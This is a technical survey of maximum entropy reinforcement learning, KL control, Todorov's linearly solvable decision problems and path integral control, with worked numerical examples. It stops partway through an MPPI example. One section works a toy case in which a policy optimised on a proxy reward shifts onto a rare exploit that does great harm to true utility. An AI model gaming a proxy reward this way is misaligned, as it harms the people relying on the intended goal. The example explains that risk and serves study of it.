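# Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, KL control and information-theoretic bounded rationality

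## Background: rewards, entropy, divergence and the formula they share

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, KL control and information-theoretic bounded rationality are overlapping theories of how an agent should choose when using information is penalised. Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Control theory is the older engineering field of steering systems such as rockets and robots. Bounded rationality is the study of decision-makers who lack the time or computing power to find the best option. In all of these theories, the agent seeks reward but incurs a penalty for moving its behaviour away from some default. Its best behaviour is then random. It chooses good options more often than it would by default and poor ones less often, but it does not always choose the best one.

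Physicists, control theorists, economists and machine-learning researchers have all arrived at the same short formula under different names, often without knowing of each other. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula and related ones through five fields that express the same ideas in different terms.

### Decisions over time

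The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states and actions. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action in each state.

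The return is the sum of rewards along a run, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as one now, for some γ between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step, so at γ = 0.99 a run lasts 100 steps on average.

The value V(s) of a state is the largest expected return an agent can still collect from there. Blumenthal and colleagues explain its use with a rocket that must reach a target on little fuel. Suppose the engineer already knows the best achievable future reward from every state the rocket could be in a moment from now. Choosing the thrust then takes a comparison over one step, the fuel burned now against the prospects it buys, and not a search over whole flight paths. Written as an equation, this is the Bellman equation, after Richard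 Bellman's work of the 1950s:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

Here P(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s', and the sum runs over all next states. The bracketed expression is the action value Q(s,a).

An information cost changes the maximum over actions. Without this cost, the agent always takes the highest-valued action, even if the next best is almost as good. If an error in the reward makes a bad action look slightly better than the rest, the agent takes that action every time.

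### Entropy and divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p(a) it is H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has entropy log 2 = 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats,

and a coin with two heads has none. Over n options the largest possible entropy is log n, which only the uniform distribution reaches.

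The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions. It is the average log ratio between them, taken under the first: KL(p||q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). For p the 90% coin and q the fair one,

KL(p||q) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

With the two coins exchanged, the answer is 0.511, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is infinite if p gives any probability to an option that q excludes. It is never negative, and the reason takes one line. Since log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1,

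−KL(p||q) = Σ p(a) log(q(a)/p(a)) ≤ Σ p(a) (q(a)/p(a) − 1) ≤ 0,

and equality holds only when p and q agree everywhere.

The 0.368 nats above equal the entropy of the fair coin minus that of the biased one, 0.693 − 0.325. In general, the divergence of a distribution p over n options from the uniform distribution is log n − H(p), so the lower the entropy of p, the larger its divergence from uniform.

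### One decision with a price on information

Take a single decision, with a reward r(a) for each action. The agent has a base policy π0, from which departures cost something, and it looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − λ KL(π||π0).

The positive number λ is the temperature. It is a price, in units of reward per nat of divergence.

To find the best policy, let Z = Σ π0(a) exp(r(a)/λ) and define

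g(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z.

This is a proper probability distribution, because Z is the sum of the numerators. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(a) = λ log(g(a)/π0(a)) + λ log Z. Now put that expression into J:

J(π) = λ log Z + λ Σ π(a) log(g(a)/π0(a)) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a))

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π||g).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when π equals g. So g is the one best policy, and the best achievable value of the objective is

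λ log Z = λ log Σ π0(a) exp(r(a)/λ).

The policy g is the Gibbs policy, and λ log Z is the soft value. Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q*, prove the result this way and identify it with the Donsker–Varadhan formula from large deviations theory, the study of rare events. (Their printed version omits the temperature in front of the logarithm, which is correct only when the temperature is 1.) The last line of the derivation also shows that any policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly λ KL(π||g). Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same identity for whole trajectories, with the action value Q replacing r and the soft value replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation.

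Ratios make the formula easier to read. For two actions a and b,

g(a)/g(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ).

The agent multiplies the base odds of two actions by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap between their rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its choice probabilities. An action with base probability zero keeps probability zero whatever its reward, but one with a tiny base probability can become dominant if its reward is high enough. Rewards and temperature affect choices only through their ratio, so one can't interpret a temperature without knowing the scale of the rewards. The economists Matějka and McKay note in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that multiplying all payoffs by c has the same effect on choices as dividing the cost of information by c.

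At the extremes the formula gives back familiar agents. As λ grows without limit, every factor exp(r(a)/λ) tends to 1, so the Gibbs policy tends to π0. For large λ the sum Z is close to 1 plus the base policy's expected reward divided by λ, and the soft value therefore tends to that expected reward. For small λ, write m for the highest reward among actions that π0 allows, and take it out of the sum:

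λ log Z = m + λ log Σ π0(a) exp((r(a) − m)/λ).

As λ falls to zero, every term with a reward below the maximum, m, vanishes. The sum tends to the total base probability of the best actions, so λ times its logarithm tends to zero and the soft value tends to m. The policy then puts all its probability on the best action. If several actions tie, they share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

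When π0 is uniform over n actions, the divergence is log n − H(π), and the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + λ H(π) − λ log n.

The penalty is now an entropy bonus plus a constant, and the constant does not affect which policy is best. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, therefore treat entropy regularization as a special case of KL regularization. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning is this special case, and KL-regularized reinforcement learning is the general case with a stated π0. Over many steps, the constant can affect which policy is best, but it does not if every state offers the same number of actions and the agent cannot change the number of steps.

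If the divergence cannot exceed a fixed number of nats and this limit binds, the agent's best policy is again a Gibbs policy, with λ now determined by the limit. Matějka and McKay describe λ in this case as the shadow cost of information, the reward that one more unit of information would bring.

### A rare exploit among three actions

A small example shows how sharply the formula's results can change. An agent has three actions and is trained on a proxy reward that differs from the true utility, which is what its designers want.

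| | Base probability | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Second action | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Third action | 0.001 | 10 | −100 |

The first action does little and the second does some good. The third is an exploit that scores very well on the proxy and does great harm. The base policy takes it once in a thousand decisions, and the policy's expected true utility is 0.099 − 0.100 = −0.001, which is close to zero.

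At λ = 5 the exponential factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(0.2) = 1.221 and exp(2) = 7.389. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.9000, 0.1209 and 0.0074, which add up to Z = 1.0283. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.8752, 0.1176 and 0.0072. The exploit is now about seven times as likely as before, at 0.7%. The divergence from the base policy is

0.8752 log(0.8752/0.900) + 0.1176 log(0.1176/0.099) + 0.0072 log(0.0072/0.001) = −0.0244 + 0.0202 + 0.0142 = 0.010 nats.

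That is very small, about a thirty-seventh of the divergence between the two coins above, but expected true utility has dropped from −0.001 to −0.60.

At λ = 1 the factors are 1, 2.718 and 22,026. The products are 0.900, 0.269 and 22.026, which sum to Z = 23.196, so the exploit has probability 22.026/23.196 = 95%. The results for these two temperatures and others around them are as follows.

| λ | First action | Second action | Third action | KL from base (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true utility |
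|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (base policy) | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.11 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.010 | 0.19 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 74.3% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 0.49 | 1.36 | −12.1 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 95.0% | 6.36 | 9.51 | −94.9 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.91 | 10 | −100 |

The KL penalty explains why the policy shifts to the exploit between λ = 2 and λ = 1. Putting all probability on an action of base probability 0.001 gives a KL divergence of log 1000 = 6.9 nats from the base policy. At λ = 5 the penalty is 34.5 units of reward, far more than the 10 the exploit earns. At λ = 1 it is only 6.9. The exploit's probability passes 50% near λ = 1.43. These results don't depend on the true utility, which is not in the objective, but they do depend on the base policy. With a uniform base policy, the exploit would already have 77% of the probability at λ = 5.

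### Where the formula came from

The exponential form first appeared in statistical physics. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) recount its history in *Principles of maximum entropy and maximum caliber in statistical physics*. Ludwig Boltzmann looked for the most probable way to spread gas molecules over their possible states when their number and average energy are fixed. Maximizing the entropy under those two constraints gave him probabilities proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), in suitable units. In 1902 Josiah Willard Gibbs derived the exponential differently, as the only form under which the probabilities of separate parts of a system multiply. In 1948 Claude Shannon arrived at the same entropy while studying how much information a telecommunication line can carry. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, connected the two lines of work by treating the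 physics as inference from limited data and the maximum-entropy distribution as the guess that is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Replacing energy with minus the reward turns Boltzmann's distribution into the Gibbs policy with a uniform base.

Physics also supplied the term free energy. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) model a decision-maker with limited resources as maximizing expected utility minus λ times the KL divergence from its prior behaviour. They describe this quantity as a negative free energy difference, because physical systems minimize free energy. Researchers on bounded rationality often call the quantity to be maximized simply the free energy.

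Theodorou and Todorov, in *Information Theoretic views of Path Integral Control*, trace the path integral and KL methods of robotics and machine learning back to earlier control theory on the duality between free energy and divergence and on logarithmic transformations of diffusion processes. Control papers usually minimize costs rather than maximize rewards, so their signs are reversed. In *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), for example, the minimum of expected cost plus λ times the divergence equals −λ log of the average of exp(−cost/λ). Levine recounts that the framework appeared in machine learning under several names within a few years, including Kalman duality, KL-divergence control and, in Brian Ziebart's work of 2010, maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

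Economists know the uniform case as the multinomial logit, perhaps their most common model of choice among separate options. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom on how choice probabilities change when the menu changes. Mattsson and Weibull, in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derived it by assuming that the decision-maker must make an effort to avoid errors. In Matějka and McKay's model, the decision-maker instead incurs a cost to learn the payoffs before choosing. Their formula also has base probabilities, but the decision-maker selects them as part of the best strategy, whereas π0 in KL-regularized learning is an input. Liu notes that econometric work on repeated choices, such as John Rust's 1987 study of bus-engine replacement, uses soft-optimal policies to estimate the rewards behind observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning instead starts from the reward and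 looks for the policy.

Notation varies from field to field, and β is easy to misread. Liu writes β for the temperature, but Ortega and Braun, like Brekelmans and colleagues, write β for its inverse, so a large β means a high information cost in Liu's notation and a low one in theirs. Levine omits the temperature and adjusts the scale of the rewards instead. Matějka and McKay use λ for the cost of information, as do some papers on language models, such as *GIFT* (2026), a paper on post-training that calls the base policy an anchor and λ the KL coefficient. In all formulas below, λ is the multiplier on the information cost, π0 is the base policy and logarithms are natural, whatever the original notation.

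## Linearly solvable Markov decision processes

The Gibbs policy solves a single decision with one formula. Decisions over many steps are harder because the value of each next state depends on what the agent will do there, which depends on the values of the states after it. Emanuel Todorov, who studied movement and control, found a class of Markov decision processes in which an information cost makes these interdependent values easy to compute. His *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) introduced the class for discrete states, and his *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) added a continuous-time version and larger tests.

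### Choosing the next state directly

Todorov leaves out actions such as "go left". His agent chooses the next-state probabilities u(s'|s) themselves. The system also has passive dynamics p(s'|s), the probabilities with which it would move if nothing controlled it. On a graph or in a maze these are usually a random walk. At each step the agent incurs the cost

q(s) + KL(u(·|s) || p(·|s)),

where q(s) is a cost for being in state s. This is a control paper, so the agent minimizes costs, and v(s) now stands for the cost-to-go, the least expected total cost from s until the run reaches a terminal state. The temperature is fixed at 1, so the designer adjusts the scale of the state costs instead.

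Todorov describes the KL cost as the controller's expected payment. The controller sets a price for each possible next state, log(u(s'|s)/p(s'|s)), which is positive for states it makes more likely than under p and negative for states it makes less likely. When the system moves, the controller pays the price for the state reached, or collects the amount if the price is negative. The controller cannot make moves that are impossible under p, such as jumping straight to the goal or passing through a wall.

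### How the Bellman equation becomes linear

With this cost the Bellman equation is

v(s) = q(s) + min over u of Σ u(s'|s) [ log(u(s'|s)/p(s'|s)) + v(s') ].

Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which is large where the cost-to-go is small. The minimization over u is the single decision with a price on information once more, with the passive dynamics as the base and −v(s') as the reward. Its solution is therefore the Gibbs policy,

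u*(s'|s) = p(s'|s) z(s') / G(s), with G(s) = Σ p(s'|s) z(s').

The minimum itself is −log G(s), the soft value with its sign reversed. That leaves v(s) = q(s) − log G(s), and taking exponentials of both sides after a change of sign gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s'|s) z(s').

In matrix form this is z = exp(−q) P z, where P contains the passive transition probabilities and each state's exp(−q) multiplies its row of P. The equation is linear in the unknown z because q and P are known in advance.

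Todorov's linearly solvable problems don't require a search over actions. Policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary Markov decision processes, starts from a guessed policy, solves a set of linear equations for its values, uses those values to improve the policy, and repeats. In Todorov's class, solving one set of linear equations gives the optimal values, and a formula then gives the optimal control. Todorov equates this work to half a step of policy iteration.

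The equation is linear only because the agent chooses s' directly. If it chose an action that could lead to any of several next states, the exponent would contain the average of v over those states, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. When each action leads to only one next state, choosing an action amounts to choosing s'. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, show that a deterministic problem with ordinary actions and an entropy bonus is also linearly solvable. Its Bellman equation has a soft minimum, −log Σ exp(−…), in place of the usual hard minimum.

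### A biased coin and two routes to a goal

Todorov's smallest example is a coin that is fair under the passive dynamics. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The desirabilities are exp(−1) = 0.368 and 1, so the best probability of heads is

0.368 / (0.368 + 1) = 0.27.

At that bias, the expected state cost is 0.27 and the KL cost is 0.11, for a total of 0.38. A fair coin has a total cost of 0.50, and a coin forced to land tails every time has a total cost of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

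Todorov's next example is a graph on which every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. Two of its states are two steps from the goal, but his lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014), give one a cost-to-go of 2 and the other 2.6. The following layout gives 2 for state A and 2.6 for state B. Both of A's neighbours lead straight to the goal. One of B's neighbours, C, also leads straight to the goal, but the other, D, is a dead end from which the only move is back to B.

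The goal has desirability 1, so C has exp(−1) = 0.368. Both neighbours of A are like C, which gives A a desirability of 0.368 × 0.368 = 0.135 and a cost-to-go of exactly 2. At A the random walk is already optimal, and control costs nothing. For B and D there are two linear equations:

z(B) = 0.368 × [ 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × z(D) ]

z(D) = 0.368 × z(B)

Their solution is z(B) = 0.0726 and z(D) = 0.0267, so the costs-to-go are 2.62 and 3.62. From B the agent moves to C with probability 0.93. B's cost-to-go is 0.62 higher than A's. About 0.45 of this difference is the KL cost of steering, and the rest comes from the remaining chance of stepping into the dead end.

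An ordinary shortest-path calculation rates A and B as equal. Todorov describes the agent's preference for A as a preference for error tolerance, meaning for states where a task can succeed in several ways. More exactly, the agent prefers states from which the passive dynamics tend to lead to good outcomes. A would have no advantage if the random walk from it led mostly to bad outcomes.

### Solving larger problems

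The same procedure works at any size. The desirability of a terminal state is known to be exp(−q), and a linear solver finds the rest. The alternative is power iteration, which starts with z equal to 1 everywhere and repeatedly multiplies it by exp(−q) P. Todorov proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, and that it shrinks faster when state costs are larger and terminal states are easier to reach. On randomly generated problems, the number of rounds did not grow systematically with the number of states. If the run never ends and the agent minimizes its average cost per step c, then z is the leading eigenvector of the matrix exp(−q) P, with eigenvalue exp(−c). Discounting, which most of reinforcement learning relies on, makes the equation nonlinear because it replaces z(s') inside the sum with a power of z(s'), although Todorov found that the iteration converged quickly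 in that case too.

Todorov's largest test in 2009 used a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. To find shortest paths, he gave every state except the destination a cost ρ. The KL cost of a step has an upper bound, so as ρ grows, v(s)/ρ approaches the number of steps on the shortest path from s. Raising ρ is equivalent to lowering the temperature towards zero. At ρ = 40 every estimated length was too long by less than 1, so rounding down gave all the true lengths, which ran from 1 to 15. The calculation was about 5 times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same problem. If ρ is too high, some desirabilities become so small that the computer stores them as zero. Todorov tested 500 random sets of destinations at each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70, and found a comfortable range where neither this problem nor rounding caused errors. He did not time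 the method against dedicated shortest-path algorithms such as Dijkstra's.

Most decision problems come with a list of actions, each with its own cost and transition probabilities. Todorov embeds such a problem in his class by solving, in each state, for a q and a p that satisfy

q(s) + KL( p(·|s,a) || p(·|s) ) = cost of action a in s

for every action a, where p(·|s,a) are the action's own transition probabilities. These equations are linear in q and log p. He then solves the new problem and replaces each optimal control with the nearest action on the list. Here p is no longer a description of how the system behaves when left alone. It is whatever distribution makes the costs match.

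Todorov tested the embedding on a machine whose condition runs from 1 to 100 and tends to get worse. At each of 50 steps, the owner pays 0.02 times the condition and can also buy up to nine units of repair at 0.1 each. The approximate costs-to-go matched the exact ones with an R² of 0.993. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimal one, whereas a random policy performed 64% worse. In 2006, a grid world with random costs had given an R² of 0.986. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error, so these examples are the only evidence for the embedding.

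Todorov also compared the speed of three methods on a continuous control problem, the car-on-a-hill task. A car must park at a given spot on a hilly road, at low speed, using little time and energy. He divided position and velocity into a grid of 101 by 101 states. Power iteration on z, policy iteration and value iteration (which applies the ordinary Bellman equation repeatedly) reached equally good controllers, but power iteration was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration. These figures understate the saving, because Todorov counted updates and left out the search over 101 levels of acceleration that only the two standard methods need (supplementary notes to *Efficient computation of optimal actions*).

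### Z-learning

An agent can also learn z without a model of the system. After each observed move from s to s', Z-learning changes its estimate ẑ by the rule

ẑ(s) ← (1 − η) ẑ(s) + η exp(−q(s)) ẑ(s'),

where the learning rate η falls over time. If the moves come from the passive dynamics, the average of ẑ(s') over many visits approaches the sum in the linear equation. The agent thus learns the optimal costs-to-go while it wanders at random. Q-learning, the best-known method that can do this, needs a value for every action in every state, and Z-learning needs only one value per state.

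Todorov compared Z-learning with Q-learning on a grid with obstacles, up to nine possible moves from each square and a cost of 1 per step. Q-learning requires a list of actions, so he built a matching problem in which one action in each state had the optimal transition probabilities and the others had the same probabilities shifted to different squares, at the same cost. Both problems had the same optimal costs-to-go. He tuned the learning rates separately and repeated each run 10 times. Z-learning approached the correct values faster, and its policies performed better during learning. In his 2006 test, the two methods had learned equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was faster on a larger one. The task suited Z-learning because it was linearly solvable from the start.

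A random walk may seldom reach the goal, so both methods learn faster when the agent follows its current best policy. Z-learning must then weight each update by p(s'|s)/û(s'|s), where û is the policy the agent is following. The agent can compute this weight only if it has a model of the passive dynamics p.

### Combining solutions and changing goals

Sums of solutions to a linear equation are also solutions. Take several tasks with the same passive dynamics and the same state costs, which differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂ and so on at the terminal states. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), considers a new task whose final cost f satisfies

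exp(−f(s)) = Σ wₖ exp(−fₖ(s))

for some weights wₖ. Its desirability is then Σ wₖ zₖ(s) in every state, with no further optimization. The optimal control is a mixture of the old controls, in which control k has a share proportional to wₖ zₖ(s). The mixture therefore leans towards the tasks that are cheap to complete from the current state.

The rule covers "reach this target or that one", because f is low wherever any of the fₖ is low, but it does not cover "reach both". Todorov applied it to a model of a human arm with about 20 million discrete states, which his solver handled in under two minutes. He mixed the controllers for two distant targets, and the resulting controller moved the hand to one or the other depending on where it started. It could also switch targets if something disturbed the hand on the way. Jonsson and Gómez (2016), in *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision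 Problems*, break a large task into smaller linearly solvable ones and learn them simultaneously with a hierarchical form of Z-learning. Their method clearly outperformed earlier hierarchical methods on two standard tests, one with a taxi and one with automated factory vehicles.

Linearity also lets an agent replan with little computation when its goals change. The solution of the linear system is a matrix times the exponentiated rewards at the terminal states. The matrix does not depend on those rewards, so an agent can compute it once and reuse it for any new goals. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) calls this matrix the default representation and proposes that the brain stores something like it. Rats shocked at one end of a maze avoid the path to it on the next trial, and the model reproduces this without relearning. On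 simulated decision trees seven levels deep with random costs, the model's total cost came close to the minimum, even with a uniform default policy.

Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, developed ways to learn this matrix from experience when rewards vary from state to state. They also developed a version for state-action pairs. An agent can use it to compute a new policy when terminal rewards change, without knowing the transition probabilities, but has to learn the matrix again if non-terminal rewards change.

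### Recovering costs from behaviour

Inverse control starts from observed behaviour and looks for the costs behind it. In an ordinary Markov decision process many different cost functions make the same policy optimal. In Todorov's class the policy and the passive dynamics together determine the state costs. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, estimate v by minimizing

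L(v) = Σ a(s) v(s) + Σ b(s) log Σ p(s'|s) exp(−v(s')),

where a(s) counts how often a transition ended in s and b(s) how often one started there. Apart from a constant, L is the negative log-likelihood of the data. It is convex, so a search downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The state costs then follow from q(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s'|s) exp(−v(s')). Earlier methods guessed a cost, solved the whole control problem, compared the result with the data and guessed again.

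Dvijotham and Todorov tested the method on ordinary grid-world decision problems, which they first embedded as linearly solvable ones. They supplied the optimal policy's exact visit frequencies, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. The recovered policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on one of size 40, and the method was faster than three earlier ones at every size. They also showed that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, published by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, solves the special case of uniform passive dynamics. It gave the same answer but took about 20 times as long. They consider uniform passive dynamics a poor assumption for physical systems, because a body or machine has dynamics of its own that a good controller exploits. However, the general method will recover the wrong costs if the analyst specifies the wrong passive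 dynamics p.

### The price of linearity, and what later work relaxed

Todorov regards the KL form of the control cost as a mild restriction. The more serious restriction is that controls and noise must be able to cause the same transitions. As Dvijotham and Todorov put it, anything the controller can accomplish could also happen by chance, and vice versa. A vehicle that can only accelerate forwards but can be pushed sideways by wind violates this restriction.

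The control cost also depends on the noise in the passive dynamics. The rarer a transition is under those dynamics, the higher the control cost of forcing it, so steering a nearly deterministic system has a very high control cost even if the real motor would use hardly any energy. The designer can compensate by raising the state costs, but only until exp(−q) becomes too small to compute with.

Another objection is that an engineer normally chooses a force, to which noise is then added, rather than the next-state distribution itself. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) points out that choosing this distribution freely implies a noncausal controller, which would in effect have to know the noise before it occurs. The paper reformulates KL control for continuous spaces to avoid this assumption, and methods that estimate z from sampled trajectories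 still work in the new formulation.

Piray and Daw show how a linear method can fail when outcomes depend on chance. They solve the linear problem as if the agent had full control, then pick the actions that come closest to the ideal transitions. This works on a two-step gambling task common in psychology. It fails on a task where the first choice leads either to a state in which every action wins or loses 10 with equal probability, or to a state with a better average, because the method selects the gamble. At a temperature of 1, the gamble's value under the linear equation is log(0.5 e^10 + 0.5 e^−10) = 9.3, although its true average is 0. The value is too high because the equation assumes the agent can make the win almost certain for a penalty of about 0.7 nats.

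*Linearly Solvable Markov Games* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) removes the rule about controls and noise by adding an opponent. The controller shifts a passive distribution over control signals, an adversary shifts it again, and the system can then respond with any random dynamics. The Bellman equation is linear in v itself, even with discounting, and both running and final costs can be combined. At the optimum the two players' shifts cancel out, so v is the cost of the passive policy. The controller's half of the solution is still usable on its own, and on the car-on-a-hill task it looked much like the controller from the original method. But it solves a different problem, acting against a very strong opponent. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) replaces the KL divergence with the related Rényi divergences, which keep the equation linear while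 making the agent more cautious or more willing to take risks.

Kim and colleagues (2023) changed what the agent controls. Their agent cannot see the state, and the KL penalty applies to transitions between its beliefs about the state. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) builds on this work. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) uses separate KL penalties for departures from a baseline policy and departures from the baseline transition probabilities, which Todorov's formulation combines. Each penalty has its own weight, so a designer can choose how far the agent may stray from the baseline policy without also choosing how optimistically or pessimistically it plans for random transitions.

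## Path integral control

Solving Todorov's linear equation requires a list of states. A robot arm has continuous joint angles and speeds, and the number of points in a grid over them grows exponentially with the number of joints. Path integral control avoids the grid by simulating random trajectories and averaging over them. Hilbert Kappen derived the method in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005) for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. The name comes from physics, where a path integral is a sum over all the paths a particle could take.

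### From a nonlinear equation to an average over paths

In one dimension, Kappen's system moves according to

dx = (f(x,t) + u) dt + dξ.

The drift f can be any function, u is the control, and dξ is Gaussian noise with variance ν dt over a short time dt. The controller incurs a cost of q(x,t) + ½Ru² per unit of time, where R sets the price of control, and an end cost φ(x) when the run stops. Let v(x,t) be the cost-to-go. As the time steps shrink to zero, the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

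−∂v/∂t = min over u of [ q + ½Ru² + (f + u)v′ + ½νv″ ],

where v′ and v″ are the first and second derivatives in x. The best control is u = −v′/R, which pushes the system towards lower cost-to-go. Substituting it back leaves a term −(v′)²/(2R), so the equation is nonlinear.

Kappen now sets v = −λ log z, the same exponential transform as Todorov's. The squared term becomes −(λ²/2R)(z′/z)², and the noise term ½νv″ becomes (λν/2)(z′/z)² − (λν/2)z″/z. The two squares cancel if λ = νR, which leaves a linear equation:

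∂z/∂t = (q/λ)z − fz′ − ½νz″.

In his longer paper of the same year, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen traces the transform to Schrödinger's quantum mechanics and says Fleming first used it in control in 1978.

The Feynman–Kac formula expresses the solution of such an equation as an average over random paths. Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal (2010), in *A Generalized Path Integral Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, use it to write

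z(x,t) = E[ exp(−S/λ) ], where S = φ(final x) + ∫ q dt.

The average is over trajectories that start at x and run without control. Over one short step, z(x,t) equals exp(−q dt/λ) times the average of z at the next position, which is Todorov's discrete equation again. Repeating this step until the end of the run multiplies the factors into exp(−S/λ). The cost-to-go, −λ log E[exp(−S/λ)], is therefore the negative of the soft value, with whole trajectories in place of actions.

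Kappen computes the optimal control from the same simulations by weighting each trajectory by exp(−S/λ) and averaging the first random kick, dξ. If the trajectories that drifted left at the start have low S, the controller steers left. This control is a fixed function of position and time, so any randomness in the behaviour comes from the noise in the system.

### Why the quadratic cost is a KL divergence

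Over a short time dt, the uncontrolled system moves by a Gaussian amount with mean f dt and variance ν dt. Control shifts the mean to (f + u) dt and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance:

(u dt)² / (2ν dt) = u² dt / (2ν).

Multiplying this divergence by λ = νR gives the control cost, ½Ru² dt. Divergences add up along a trajectory, so the expected control cost of a run is λ times the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled distributions over paths. Girsanov's theorem makes this calculation rigorous in continuous time. The best distribution over paths is then a Gibbs distribution, with the uncontrolled distribution as its base and −S as the reward.

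The condition λ = νR ties the control cost to the noise, as in Todorov's problems. With several controls, the matrix of control costs must be proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance. Theodorou and colleagues justify this condition by arguing that a system needs strong control to recover from large disturbances.

### Putting off a choice

Kappen's theory predicts that noise can change what a good controller does, and not just how accurately it does it. In his example, a particle travels at constant speed towards a wall with two very narrow openings, at x = 1 and x = −1, while noise and control push it sideways. With time T left before the wall, the best control is

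u = (1/T) [ tanh(x/(νT)) − x ].

Close to the middle line, tanh(x/(νT)) is about x/(νT), so the control changes sign at T = 1/ν. The controller pushes the particle back towards the middle while T is greater than 1/ν, and outwards once T is smaller. With ν = 1 and x = 0.5, the control is −0.13 at T = 2, towards the middle, and +0.52 at T = 0.5, towards the nearer opening. A controller that ignored the noise would already push outwards at T = 2, with a control of +0.25. Much of that early effort would be wasted, because the noise may still carry the particle to either opening.

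Noise can also change which route is best. In Kappen's example, a drunken spider can walk home over a bridge 0.2 units wide, which takes four units of time, or take the longer way around a lake. With ν = 0.001, the spider's uncontrolled sway over the crossing time has a standard deviation of 0.06, and the bridge is the better route. With ν = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.63 and a spider on the bridge would almost certainly drown, so the best path goes around the lake, well clear of the bank.

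### The algorithm, with one update by hand

Model predictive control plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from wherever the system has ended up. Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, uses exponential weights for the planning. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, run the following loop:

1. Start from the current plan, a sequence of controls for the next few seconds.
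2. Add Gaussian noise to make K perturbed plans, and simulate each one with a model of the system.
3. Add up the cost S of each simulated trajectory.
4. Give each one a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ), scaled so that the weights sum to 1.
5. Change the plan by the weighted average of the noise.
6. Apply the first control, move the rest of the plan forward one step, and repeat.

Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and at each step moves by the amount of its control. Its target is position 2, and the cost is its squared distance from the target after two steps. The current plan is (0, 0), which has a cost of 4. The calculation below uses four noise samples and λ = 1.

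| Noise added | Final position | Cost | exp(−(cost − 0.25)) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.863 |
| (1.0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 4 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| (−1.0, −0.5) | −1.5 | 12.25 | 0.000006 | 0.000 |

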